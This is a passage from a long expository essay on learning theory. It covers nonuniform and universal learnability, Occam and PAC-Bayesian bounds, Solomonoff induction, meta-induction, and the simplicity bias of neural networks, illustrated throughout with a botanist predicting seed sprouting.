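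Divide the positive integers into consecutive blocks, with 2n numbers in block n: 1 to 2, 3 to 6, 7 to 12, and so on. Suppose the functions in Hₙ produced every labelling of block n with zeros and ones. The opponent could then spread the distribution evenly over that block, and by the coin-toss argument, one of the labellings would make the error after n examples exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. But by assumption, the learner does better than that on every function in Hₙ. So for each n, at least one labelling of block n does not come from any function in Hₙ.

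Let f take this missing labelling on every block, and join the values with straight lines. Then f is continuous and stays between 0 and 1, but it is not in H₁, H₂ or any other set on the list. This contradicts the assumption that every target is in one of these sets, so no such learner exists.

The argument follows an exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book, which proves the same for any yes/no class that shatters an infinite set. It does not work on the closed interval from 0 to 1, because any infinite set of inputs there crowds together around some point, and a continuous function cannot keep switching between 0 and 1 ever closer to that point. It does work on the open interval from 0 to 1, because the inputs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … crowd together only at 0, where the function need not have a value.

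A class of yes/no functions is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it can be split into a list of classes H₁, H₂, H₃, …, each with finite VC dimension. Benedek and Itai proved this in 1994, according to *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020), and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the same criterion for their version of the definition. The criterion covers the botanist's rules with any number of temperature ranges. It also covers rules that output yes where some polynomial is positive, since polynomials of degree n give VC dimension n + 1.

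Continuous functions on the closed interval can be covered by a similar list of classes. For an accuracy of 0.1, the class Hₙ can consist of the functions that change by at most 0.05 between inputs at most 1/n apart. But the list has to change with the accuracy. By the Baire category theorem, if a single list covers all continuous functions, some class on it contains functions arbitrarily close to every continuous function within a fixed distance of a particular one. That class shatters sets of every size at some fixed margin, so its fat-shattering dimension at that margin is infinite.

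### When to stop collecting

A botanist who knows only that her target is continuous cannot work out how many patches she needs. Even on the bounded interval, the number depends on k, which depends on the function she is trying to learn. Of the three definitions, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider only PAC learning useful for deciding in advance how many examples to collect.

The learner also cannot judge her accuracy by her error on the examples she learned from. With exact labels, the nearest-neighbour rule makes no mistakes on those examples, whatever the target. It therefore lacks what Sterkenburg calls a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee, under which the error on the examples is close to the true error.

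She can, however, test the rule on fresh patches. With 1,000 of them, the average miss is within 0.05 of the true error with probability above 0.98. If the result is poor, she can double her sample and test again, using a slightly larger test set each time to keep the total risk of a misleading test small. For every continuous function and every distribution, this procedure eventually stops with a good guess, but she cannot put a limit on how long it will take. After a thousand examples from a row of 100,000 tents, the nearest example almost always lies in another cell, and she would expect a test error of about 0.33, the same as for a row of ten million.

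Noise makes the situation worse. If she plants single seeds and the results look like coin tosses, sprouting may be random, in which case more data will not help, or it may depend on temperature in a pattern too fine for her sample to show. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that when a merely consistent learner fails, the user cannot tell whether it needs more examples or has already reached the smallest possible error.

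They also show that consistency is a weak requirement. On the whole numbers, a learner that memorises its examples and gives a fixed answer everywhere else is universally consistent. Almost any learner becomes consistent on such inputs if it switches to memorisation whenever its guaranteed error is too large. They conclude that consistency is a poor reason to prefer one learner to another.

### Arbitrarily slow convergence

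The error of a consistent learner can also fall very slowly. Suppose the inputs are positive whole numbers and the probability of an input above i is 1/log₂(i + 2). A sample of m examples contains at most m different numbers, so the unseen numbers have a total probability of at least 1/log₂(m + 2). If a coin toss decides each number's label and straight lines join the labelled points into a continuous function, the expected error of any learner is at least half that probability.

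| Examples | Smallest possible expected error, at least |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.050 |
| 1 million | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.010 |

These figures are averages over all targets, but a single target can be hard at infinitely many sample sizes. For each m, at least a third of all targets have an expected error of at least a quarter of the unseen probability, because otherwise the average would be less than half of it. Some target must therefore have an expected error this large for infinitely many m. The opponent can also choose a distribution whose tail shrinks more slowly.

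Cover showed in 1968 that the nearest-neighbour rule can converge arbitrarily slowly, and Luc Devroye published a similar result for every learner in 1982. In the general theorem stated by Bousquet and colleagues, for any learner and any sequence R(m) that goes to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution with noise-free labels for which the learner's expected error is at least R(m) for infinitely many m. The proof needs only an infinite list of inputs such that functions in the class produce every labelling of every finite part of the list.

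Continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 meet this condition for the inputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, but the hard target may then switch between 0 and 1 infinitely often near 0. Such a target is a limit of continuous functions but is not continuous.

Tents of decreasing height solve this problem. The opponent divides the interval into pieces, with piece j running from 2⁻ʲ to 2¹⁻ʲ, and splits piece j into 2mⱼ cells. In each cell, a coin toss decides between zero and a tent of height 1/j. The heights shrink towards 0, so the curve is continuous. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the expected error after mⱼ examples is at least 2⁻ʲ/(8j). This bound does not depend on mⱼ, so the opponent can choose mⱼ large enough that R(mⱼ) is far below it. By the same counting as before, a single continuous curve has an error above R(m) for infinitely many m. Convergence can therefore be arbitrarily slow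 even for noise-free continuous targets on a bounded interval with a known, uniform distribution.

### Universal learning rates

For smaller classes, we can ask how fast the error falls for a fixed target and distribution. Bousquet and colleagues call a class *universally learnable at rate R* if one learner has an expected error of at most C × R(cm) after m examples, where the constants C and c may depend on the target and the distribution. They proved that for every class of at least three yes/no functions, the best possible rate is exponential, proportional to 1/m, or arbitrarily slow.

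Cut-offs illustrate the first two. If inputs and cut-offs are whole numbers, the learner makes no more mistakes once it has seen the warmest "no" and the coolest "yes" that ever occur, and the probability of still missing one of them falls exponentially. With real numbers, a gap always remains around the cut-off and shrinks only like 1/m.

These rates have little to do with the VC dimension. Suppose the botanist's jars stand on infinitely many shelves, with k jars on shelf k, and all the species that sprout are on one shelf. The class of possible labellings shatters every shelf, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not PAC learnable. But she can predict that no seed will sprout until she sees one sprout. After that she knows the shelf, only finitely many labellings remain, and her expected error falls exponentially.

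The rate for a class depends on whether it has either of two kinds of infinite tree. In a *Littlestone tree*, each node is an input with one branch for "yes" and one for "no", and some function in the class agrees with the answers along any finite path. Cut-offs on the real line have an infinite Littlestone tree, since there is always another temperature to ask about between the warmest "no" and the coolest "yes". Classes without an infinite Littlestone tree have exponential rates. The second kind of tree is similar, but each node is a set of inputs, with one input at the first level, two at the second and so on, and a branch for every labelling of the set. Classes with an infinite tree of the second kind have arbitrarily slow rates, and classes with only an infinite Littlestone tree have the rate 1/m. The learners that achieve the best rates come from the theory of infinite games. In some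 classes with exponential rates, a learner that fits every example can still be arbitrarily slow.

The results are different for real-valued functions. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) summarises earlier work on exact labels. That work determined the best rate for every class when the error counts only misses above a cut-off, but found infinitely many possible rates for the average absolute difference, the error used here. Two other papers drop the assumption that the class contains the target. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) studies empirical risk minimisation, and *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) studies learners in general. The latter also needs a broader notion of rate, because some classes only come arbitrarily close to a given rate.

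### Is the rule free of bias?

On the real line, the nearest-neighbour rule eventually learns every target when the labels are exact, without searching through a function class. It is still biased in Mitchell's sense, because it selects some functions over others that fit the same examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David say it assumes that nearby points are likely to have the same label.

The choice of distance is part of this bias. Suppose no seeds sprouted at 10 °C and all of them did at 20 °C. The rule predicts no sprouting at 14.5 °C, since 10 is closer. If the botanist measures distance by the ratio of the temperatures instead of their difference, 20 is closer and the rule predicts sprouting. Both rules eventually learn every continuous function of positive temperatures, and the data so far give no reason to prefer either.

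The bias does harm for some targets. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability, and the target is 1 at even numbers and 0 at odd ones, joined by straight lines. After about 690 draws, the learner has seen half of the numbers. For most unseen numbers, the closest seen number is adjacent and has the opposite label, so the rule is wrong on about 80 per cent of unseen numbers. Its error is about 0.4, while a learner that answers 0.5 for every unseen number has an error of 0.25. After 10,000 draws, the rule has seen practically every number and its error is close to zero.

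So more data eventually corrects the bias, but at any given sample size the bias determines the predictions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, cites a 2011 paper by Shai Ben-David, Nathan Srebro and Ruth Urner for the lesson that every learner has restrictive assumptions. He adds that free lunches may exist if the notion of success is weak enough, and universal consistency is a very weak one.

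Even in the limit, the rule's success depends on the space of inputs. A continuous target gives similar labels to inputs that are close enough together. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2020) uses this to prove convergence for continuous targets in every separable metric space, a very large family of spaces with a notion of distance. This argument can fail for targets that jump. Györfi and colleagues describe a normal distribution on a space with infinitely many dimensions, and a set that has positive probability but makes up a vanishing share of every small ball. If the target is 1 on this set and 0 elsewhere, averages over small balls approach 0 even around points where the target is 1. For some other distributions on such spaces, averaging the k nearest labels fails however k grows, as long as it grows more slowly than m. Other rules still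 succeed there, including one that groups the inputs around randomly drawn prototypes and averages the labels within each group.

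## Computable functions ranked by program length

The most general bias considered here is a preference for functions with short programs. It excludes only functions that no program can compute, so the botanist does not have to choose between intervals, slope limits and waves in advance. She prefers the shortest program that fits her data.

Suppose she records temperatures as finite decimals, which a program can read, and fixes a programming language in which every program is a string of bits. Each program finishes with an end mark, so no program is the beginning of another. If someone writes bits by tossing a fair coin, the first n tosses spell out a particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ. No sequence of tosses can begin with two different programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as a prior.

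### The Occam bound

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simple explanations. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth brought it into Valiant's framework in *Occam's razor* (1987), showing that any fast method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations is also a fast PAC learner.

Suppose the target has a program of K bits and the learner returns the shortest program that fits all m examples. That program has at most K bits, because the target's own program fits. Every program of at most K bits has a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ, and the weights add up to at most 1, so there are at most 2ᴷ such programs. By the finite-class bound, the learner's guess therefore has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

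m ≥ (1/ε)(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

For K = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 10 × (693.1 + 3.0), or about 6,960 examples. Each additional bit in the target's program adds about seven examples.

The formula also holds for real-valued functions between 0 and 1 if the labels are exact, because a guess that is off by more than ε on average must differ from the target on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It can give very different sample sizes for functions that satisfy the same slope limit. A program of a few lines can describe a row of 100,000 identical tents, so a modest sample is enough to learn it. If coin tosses decide which of the 100,000 cells have a tent, the program has to contain the results of the tosses. At most one such row in 1,024 has a program of 99,990 bits or fewer, and for 100,000 bits the formula gives about 693,000 examples.

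The chapter *Occam's Razor*, from a textbook by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, describes this kind of learning as compression. The labels of 6,960 examples take up 6,960 bits, so a 1,000-bit program that reproduces them from the inputs compresses them to about a seventh of their size. A program that stores all the examples in a table also reproduces the labels, but it is longer than the list of labels, and we would not expect it to predict the labels of new examples.

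Weaker compression also suffices, as long as program length grows more slowly than the sample size. If a learner finds programs of at most 10√m bits for m examples, the same formula requires about 4,900 examples. If the programs have up to 10 × m^0.9 bits, it requires about 2.6 × 10¹⁸.

### A sample size that depends on the target

The botanist can calculate how many examples she needs in advance only if she knows K. No single number works for all computable functions, because programs can produce every labelling of any finite set of temperatures. As with the nearest-neighbour rule on a bounded interval, the sample size depends on the target but not on the example distribution. The proof that rules out such a sample size for continuous functions on the whole line does not apply here, because there are only countably many programs.

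The shortest-program learner has an advantage over the nearest-neighbour rule when she has to decide whether to stop. With the weights 2⁻ⁿ as the prior, the PAC-Bayesian bound guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that every program that fits all m examples has an error of at most

(n ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m,

where n is its own length in bits. If she finds a fitting program of 400 bits after 6,000 examples, she can put its error at 0.047 or less without knowing K. To check at several sample sizes, she has to divide δ among the checks.

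### Why no computer can run the ideal learner

To find the shortest program that fits, the learner has to try programs in order of length. Some of them run for a long time without producing an output, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. The learner may wait forever if it waits for every program to finish, but if it gives up on one, it may miss the shortest program that fits. Running all programs side by side will eventually turn up one that fits, but a shorter one that also fits may still be running.

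If the botanist knows that 1,000 bits are enough, she can run all programs of up to that length side by side and choose the first one that fits her data. That program may run forever on some new temperatures, but those count as errors, so the bound covers them too. This learner is computable, but it may have to run up to about 10³⁰¹ programs.

### Solomonoff induction

The Occam bound assumes that training and test inputs come independently from one distribution. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that does without this assumption, and Leonid Levin later gave it a rigorous form. It predicts the next bit of a sequence, such as the record of whether one seed sprouted each day, in the following steps:

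1. Take every program that assigns probabilities to the next bit, given the bits so far.
2. Give each program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ.
3. Predict with the weighted average of all their probabilities.
4. When the next bit arrives, multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, and rescale the weights.

Suppose there are only three programs. One treats each bit as a fair coin toss and has weight 1/2, another always predicts 1 and has weight 1/4, and a third predicts alternating bits starting with 0 and has weight 1/8. After 0, 1, 0, 1, the program that always predicts 1 has weight 0. The coin-toss program's weight has fallen to 1/32, while the alternating program still has 1/8. The weighted average now assigns a probability of 0.9 to the next bit being 0.

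The usual penalty for such predictions is the *log loss*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the bit that occurs. This loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and zero for a probability of 1. Solomonoff's mixture gives any sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that a K-bit program gives it. Its total loss therefore exceeds the program's by at most K bits, regardless of the sequence's length or who chose it. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the whole sequence perfectly, the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times.

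The mixture also learns random patterns. If some computable probability rule generates the sequence, its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who published it in 1963. For any computable predictor, consider a sequence in which each next bit is one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's mixture learns all computable sequences, so no program can compute its predictions. A program can approximate them ever more closely, but it cannot determine how close its approximation is.

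### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language. A rule that uses intervals is shorter in a language with a command for "interval" than in one without it. The *invariance theorem* limits this difference. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another with a translator, so for every function, the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator.

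For a fixed pair of languages, this constant becomes negligible relative to the length of the sequence as the sequence grows, but it can matter a lot for a finite sample. If the botanist's target takes 1,000 bits in one language and a translator takes 2,000, the bound rises from about 6,960 examples to about 20,800. She may pick any general-purpose language, so the difference for a particular function can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg adds that for any two versions of Solomonoff's mixture, there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree.

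The proof of the Occam bound works for any weights that add up to at most 1, including weights that favour long programs, so it does not require simplicity in any ordinary sense. For this reason, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes the common idea that such bounds explain or even prove Occam's razor. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, whom Sterkenburg quotes, conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The guarantee holds only if the user fixes the language before seeing the data. After seeing 6,960 examples, anyone can design a language in which a table of those examples has a one-bit program, but the guarantee then no longer applies.

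### Learning which bias works

Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter defend Solomonoff induction in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) by pointing out that our world is full of structure. They say the no-free-lunch theorems do not account for this structure and so make general learning look futile, contrary to our experience. They hold that Solomonoff induction assumes only that there is some structure, of an unspecified kind.

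This is an appeal to past success, which is how many people would justify a bias. The botanist uses intervals for the next plant because they have worked for many others. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past success cannot be the ultimate source of a bias, because learning which bias works is itself a learning problem.

Suppose the botanist has determined the full rules of 100 plants at the same twenty temperatures, and every rule was an interval. She now has 100 examples of an unknown function that takes a plant as input and gives one of 1,048,576 possible rules as output. If there are 150 plants in all, each possible rule for plant 101 occurs in the same number of the assignments that fit her examples, as each value did in the 19-value example. Ebtekar and colleagues call this the *meta-no-free-lunch* result. The botanist may well be right to expect another interval, but she is then assuming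 that plants resemble one another. If she justifies that assumption by the resemblances she found within other groups of species, the same count applies to groups of species.

One can object that counting all assignments equally is a strong assumption, as it is in Wolpert's average over all targets. Ebtekar and colleagues need only the weaker claim that the examples exclude none of the possible rules for plant 101, so any preference among those rules has to come from something other than the examples.

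Ebtekar and colleagues apply the argument to evolution with a toy model. Each creature in an infinite population carries a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day brings one number x, and only creatures whose function maps x to itself survive. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer those correctly. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in nineteen passes on day four when the number is new. Natural selection works here like Bayesian updating with the original population as the prior, so it cannot create a useful bias that the population lacked. They think the real starting population was uneven, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which makes functions with simple circuits more common.

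### A preference for what is accessible

Since experience cannot supply the first bias, Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias toward methods that are *accessible*, meaning that a short program can produce them from the information the learner already has. This information, which they call the learner's *vantage point*, may include books, data, software and, for a living creature, its genes. Next year's stock prices are inaccessible to everyone. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title.

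Formally, Solomonoff's machine gets a second input tape, q, which holds everything in the vantage point. Programs can read anything on q, so a short program can now fetch a long piece of existing software and run it. This also reduces the problem of choosing a language, because q can contain every language the learner has access to.

Their main theorem compares this predictor with any other predictor p on any finite sequence x of bits:

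loss of the mixture − loss of p ≤ I(p : x) + c.

Here I(p : x) is the number of bits by which p's code shortens the description of x when q is already given. The constant c depends only on the underlying machine. So a rival can outperform the learner by a large margin only if its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks.

Suppose one rival has next season's results for 10,000 seeds written into its code. It can win by up to about 10,000 bits. Another rival contains a short method and a million random bits unrelated to the seeds. Solomonoff's original bound would allow it a lead of about a million bits, because the bound depends on the length of the whole program. Under the new theorem, the random bits give the rival practically no advantage. A second theorem limits how well informed a generated rival can be. If a program of r bits generates a predictor, even using coin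 tosses, the predictor's expected information about the data, beyond what is in q, is at most r bits plus a constant.

Ebtekar and colleagues concede that their predictor may be inaccurate, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do substantially better. If coin tosses decide which seeds sprout, every method fails and the theorem still holds. The theorem therefore doesn't give the number of examples the botanist needs. It also takes the vantage point as given, so the learner starts with any misleading information that q contains. More information does not always help. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, which is useless because directions to a particular book would be as long as the book.

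### Guarantees that depend on the ordering

Sterkenburg is more sceptical in two papers from 2026. In one, he argues that the long-run success of Solomonoff induction has little to do with Occam's razor. The mixture eventually learns every computable pattern because it gives every computable predictor some positive weight. Any other positive weights would also work, including ones that favour longer programs up to lengths greater than anyone will ever examine.

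He also doubts that approximating the mixture is a useful goal for practical methods. Any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of machine and time limit. Putnam's argument also applies to every computable approximation, so each one loses the property that made the mixture attractive. In his view, the advice to approximate the mixture amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

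Ebtekar and colleagues partly answer the first objection, because a fixed vantage point narrows the choice of machine. They accept that their predictor is not computable and describe it as a model of learning with unlimited computing time. I think their theorem gives a good reason to prefer accessible methods in principle, but it does not solve the botanist's problem of choosing among the methods she can run on 7,000 examples.

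Sterkenburg's other paper defends a limited version of Occam's razor for learning from random examples. It concerns *structural risk minimisation*, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974. The user arranges a very large class as a list of smaller classes with finite VC dimension and gives each a weight. The learner then minimises the error on the examples plus a penalty, which is higher for classes with a large VC dimension or a small weight.

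Suppose the list consists of 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. Up to a constant factor, the penalty for the class with dimension d is √((d + ln 100 + ln(1/δ))/m). A learner that searches the largest class without a penalty has the term √((100 + ln(1/δ))/m) in its guarantee. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 44 per cent smaller than this term if the best function is in class 25, and 2 per cent larger if it is only in class 100. The botanist can thus gain a lot from the penalty and lose little, even if she has no reason to believe that the true rule is in an early class. If the learner picks a function from an early class, its mistakes on the examples can still reveal a poor choice, as they can for a single class.

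Sterkenburg takes this as an answer to the philosopher John Norton, who holds that a preference for simplicity only stands in for particular background facts. Sterkenburg argues that trading some fit for simplicity is sensible even without assuming that the world is simple. But the theory does not determine which classes come first. Every way of dividing and ordering the functions has a guarantee of the same form, and the guarantee is more useful if good functions come early.

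Simplicity here is also a property of whole classes, measured by their VC dimension, rather than of single functions. When functions are ranked by program length, each class contains just one function, so the classes differ only in their weights, which depend on the programming language. Sterkenburg's defence therefore supports having some ordering, but not program length in particular. Keinath-Esmail and Louis, in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025), note that key passages in the original literature could easily lead readers to assume that its authors thought the theorems relevant to justifying Occam's razor, though only within the PAC setting.

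### Schurz's meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed a different reply to Hume in articles from 2008 onwards and in his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*. He recommends *meta-induction*, which means tracking how well all accessible methods have predicted so far and combining their predictions accordingly. The aim is to do nearly as well as the best of them, and he does not try to show that any method will succeed. Hans Reichenbach had argued along similar lines that induction succeeds if any method does, but his version of the argument did not convince many philosophers.

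The mathematics comes from *prediction with expert advice*, and with the log loss it is the same as for Solomonoff's mixture. Suppose the botanist can use eight forecasting methods for her daily seeds. She gives each a starting weight of 1/8 and updates the weights as in the steps above. Her total loss exceeds that of the best method by at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the best method has a loss of 400 bits after 1,000 days, hers is at most 403.

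This holds for every possible sequence of results, so she does not have to assume that methods that did well in the past will continue to do so. It is also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all sequences, no method, including the combination, has a loss below one bit per prediction. The bound compares her with the eight methods on the sequence that actually occurs, where one may do much better than the others.

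Ebtekar and colleagues took the idea of accessibility from Schurz and extended the pool to all programs that can read the vantage point. Their mixture competes with more methods than the botanist's combination of eight, but nobody can run it. The botanist can run hers, and a pool of 1,000 methods would add at most ten bits to her loss. If all the methods in her pool predict badly, though, she will too.

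## Neural networks and the functions they favour

A large enough neural network can fit any finite set of examples, just as the class of all continuous functions can. Engineers routinely train networks with far more adjustable weights than examples. Haussler's bound for networks grows with the number of weights, so it gives no guarantee for networks this large, yet they often predict new data well. If the impossibility theorems are right, these networks must favour some of the functions that fit the examples over others. Since 2016, researchers have run many experiments to look for this preference.

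### Any labels on any inputs

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a network with one layer of hidden units can fit any labels on n different inputs with d coordinates, using only 2n + d weights. For a single temperature x, the network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(ax − bⱼ, 0).

Each unit gives 0 below its threshold and rises in a straight line above it. With a = 1 and one threshold just before each example, only the first unit is active at the lowest example, so w₁ alone determines the value there. The second unit is also active at the next example, and w₂ can then be chosen to give the correct label, and so on. To get the labels 0, 1, 0 at the inputs 1, 2, 3 with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the weights are 0, 2 and −6.

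The result is a broken line like the ones the opponent used against continuous functions. With 4m + 1 weights, such networks can produce every labelling of 2m points. So, by the coin-toss argument, m examples are too few for any learner whose only prior information is that the target is a network of this size.

### Training on random labels

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training might never find them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. They gave every training image a random label and left the images, the network (1,649,402 weights) and the training settings unchanged. They repeated this with a larger network on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories. In the runs below they used no regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights or training on randomly altered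 copies of the images.

| Images | Labels | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

As the no-free-lunch theorem requires, networks trained on random labels did no better on unseen images than blind guessing, which is right 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 per cent of the time on ImageNet. They still memorised the training labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels.

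The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same class of functions, the same number of examples and the same training method. A guarantee based on the VC dimension or the fat-shattering dimension covers every function in the class and every way of labelling the inputs, so it has to allow for the random-label run, where the error was 0 on the training images and about 0.9 on new ones. The same guarantee is therefore too weak to be useful for the run with true labels, and the size of the class cannot explain why that run went well.

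*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the random labels also count against the idea that training effectively searches only a small, simple part of the class. If the part searched were simple, its functions could not have fitted random labels, and there would have been errors on the training images.

Regularisation is not the explanation either. Adding a weight penalty and altering the training images raised accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. Regularisation made a larger difference on ImageNet, about 18 points, but accuracy without it was still 59.80 per cent, some 600 times better than chance.

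The experiment does not rule out that every function remains available but some are much easier to reach than others. It also does not show that a network learns nothing from training on random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks trained on random labels and then retrained on new images with real labels sometimes did better than networks without this pretraining, and sometimes worse. The pretrained networks had learned something about the images, which are not random, although the random labels had no pattern to learn.

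### Slow waves before fast ones

For curves on a line, the preference shows up during training. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) built a target by adding ten sine waves that complete 5, 10, 15, …, 50 cycles between 0 and 1, each shifted by a random amount. They sampled it at 200 evenly spaced points and trained a six-layer network with 256 units per layer and more than 250,000 weights for 80,000 steps. Every hundred steps they measured how much of each wave the network had reproduced, and averaged the results over ten runs.

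The network fitted the slow waves first. It did so even when the slowest wave had a height of only 0.1 and the fastest a height of 1, so that the fast waves accounted for most of the initial error. Rahaman and colleagues call this tendency *spectral bias*. According to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), the time to learn a wave with k cycles grows like k², so 50 cycles take a hundred times as long as five. By the same rule, the main wave in a regular row of 100,000 tents would take 400 million times as long as a wave with five cycles.

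A preference for slow waves matters because a slow wave and a fast one often fit the data equally well. At the points 1/200, 2/200, …, 1, a wave with 205 cycles has exactly the same values as a wave with five, though the two differ almost everywhere in between. A learner that favours slow waves will choose five cycles, which is right for most measurements a botanist might make but wrong for the signal from the pump that disturbed her moisture sensor a hundred times a day.

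The sine-wave experiment does not test this choice, because Rahaman and colleagues measured the network at the same 200 points it was trained on. They observed only the order of learning. Their work with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, comes closer to testing prediction. They trained a network to tell two digits apart and added a wave of noise to the labels. Fast noise hardly affected the best score on separate images, because the network fitted the true labels before it began to fit the noise. Slow noise lowered that score substantially, because the network learned it along with the digits.

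Which functions count as slowly varying also depends on how the inputs are presented. When Rahaman and colleagues bent the line of inputs into a flower-shaped curve in the plane, networks learned fast waves along the curve more easily, and the bias towards slow waves weakened as the number of petals grew. The nearest-neighbour rule has the same limitation, because its predictions change with the choice of distance.

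### Networks with random weights

Spectral bias might come from the training method. To see which functions a network favours before training, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, set the weights at random and recorded which function the network computed. Their network had seven yes/no inputs, two layers of 40 units and a yes/no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

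They drew up to 10¹⁰ settings of the weights. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice in that many draws would be about one in 10¹⁹. In fact some functions came up again and again. Ranked by how often they appeared, they closely followed the formula

P(r) = 1/(88.7 × r),

where r is the rank and 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. The most common function thus has a probability of about 1 per cent. If the formula holds for every rank, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. That figure is an extrapolation, since a sample of 10¹⁰ reveals nothing about functions much rarer than one in 10¹⁰.

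To measure simplicity, they listed each function's outputs in a fixed order as a string of 128 zeros and ones and computed the string's *Lempel-Ziv complexity*. A procedure cuts the string from left to right into pieces, each made up of the longest stretch it can copy from earlier digits plus one new digit. The fewer the pieces, the simpler the function. The string 0101… gives only three pieces however long it is, while a string of coin tosses gives many. Every function that came up frequently had low complexity. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, gave similar results. The trained network predicted poorly when the target function was complex.

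This shows that a preference exists before training, but not that it makes networks predict well. Testing that requires changing the preference while keeping everything else the same. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) does this in a ten-layer network with seven yes/no inputs, whose units apply the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function. In such a network, the preference for simple functions weakens as the initial weights are drawn from a wider distribution. The paper compares a standard deviation of 1 with one of 8.

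They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until neither made a mistake on them, then tested both on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ (2⁶⁴) functions fit the training half, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance, whatever the target. On simple targets, the network with the stronger preference made far fewer errors than the other. On very complex targets, both did badly. The two networks had the same function class, data and training method, so the difference on simple targets came from the strength of the preference.

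Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This is not enough to make simple functions more likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ. If each function has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only like 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as functions of complexity 20, and a network will usually learn a complex function that happens to fit the data.

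In another test they excluded every function above a chosen complexity and trained on 100 inputs. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the data. Above that point, the random learner's error rose steadily with the limit, as the finite-class formula predicts for a growing class. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, because the network could produce the extra functions but rarely did.

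The experiments with seven inputs allow this precision only because the problem is tiny. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the probabilities of functions for image collections, so they relied on similarity. Widening the distribution of the initial weights also made networks perform worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it made random networks produce more complex labellings. This agrees with the explanation, though widening the distribution may change other things in a large network besides the functions it favours.

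### A soft preference in a flexible class

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, draws the conclusion that none of this requires a new theory. He distinguishes restriction biases, which exclude functions, from *soft inductive biases*, which keep every function available and favour some of them. His simplest example is a polynomial of high degree, fitted with the penalty

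Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. With γ = 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ costs 512 times as much as the same coefficient on x. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, and if they require higher powers, the polynomial uses them. A polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty describes simple data sensibly and can also fit pure noise, so the behaviour that seemed peculiar to networks also occurs in a model that fits in one line.

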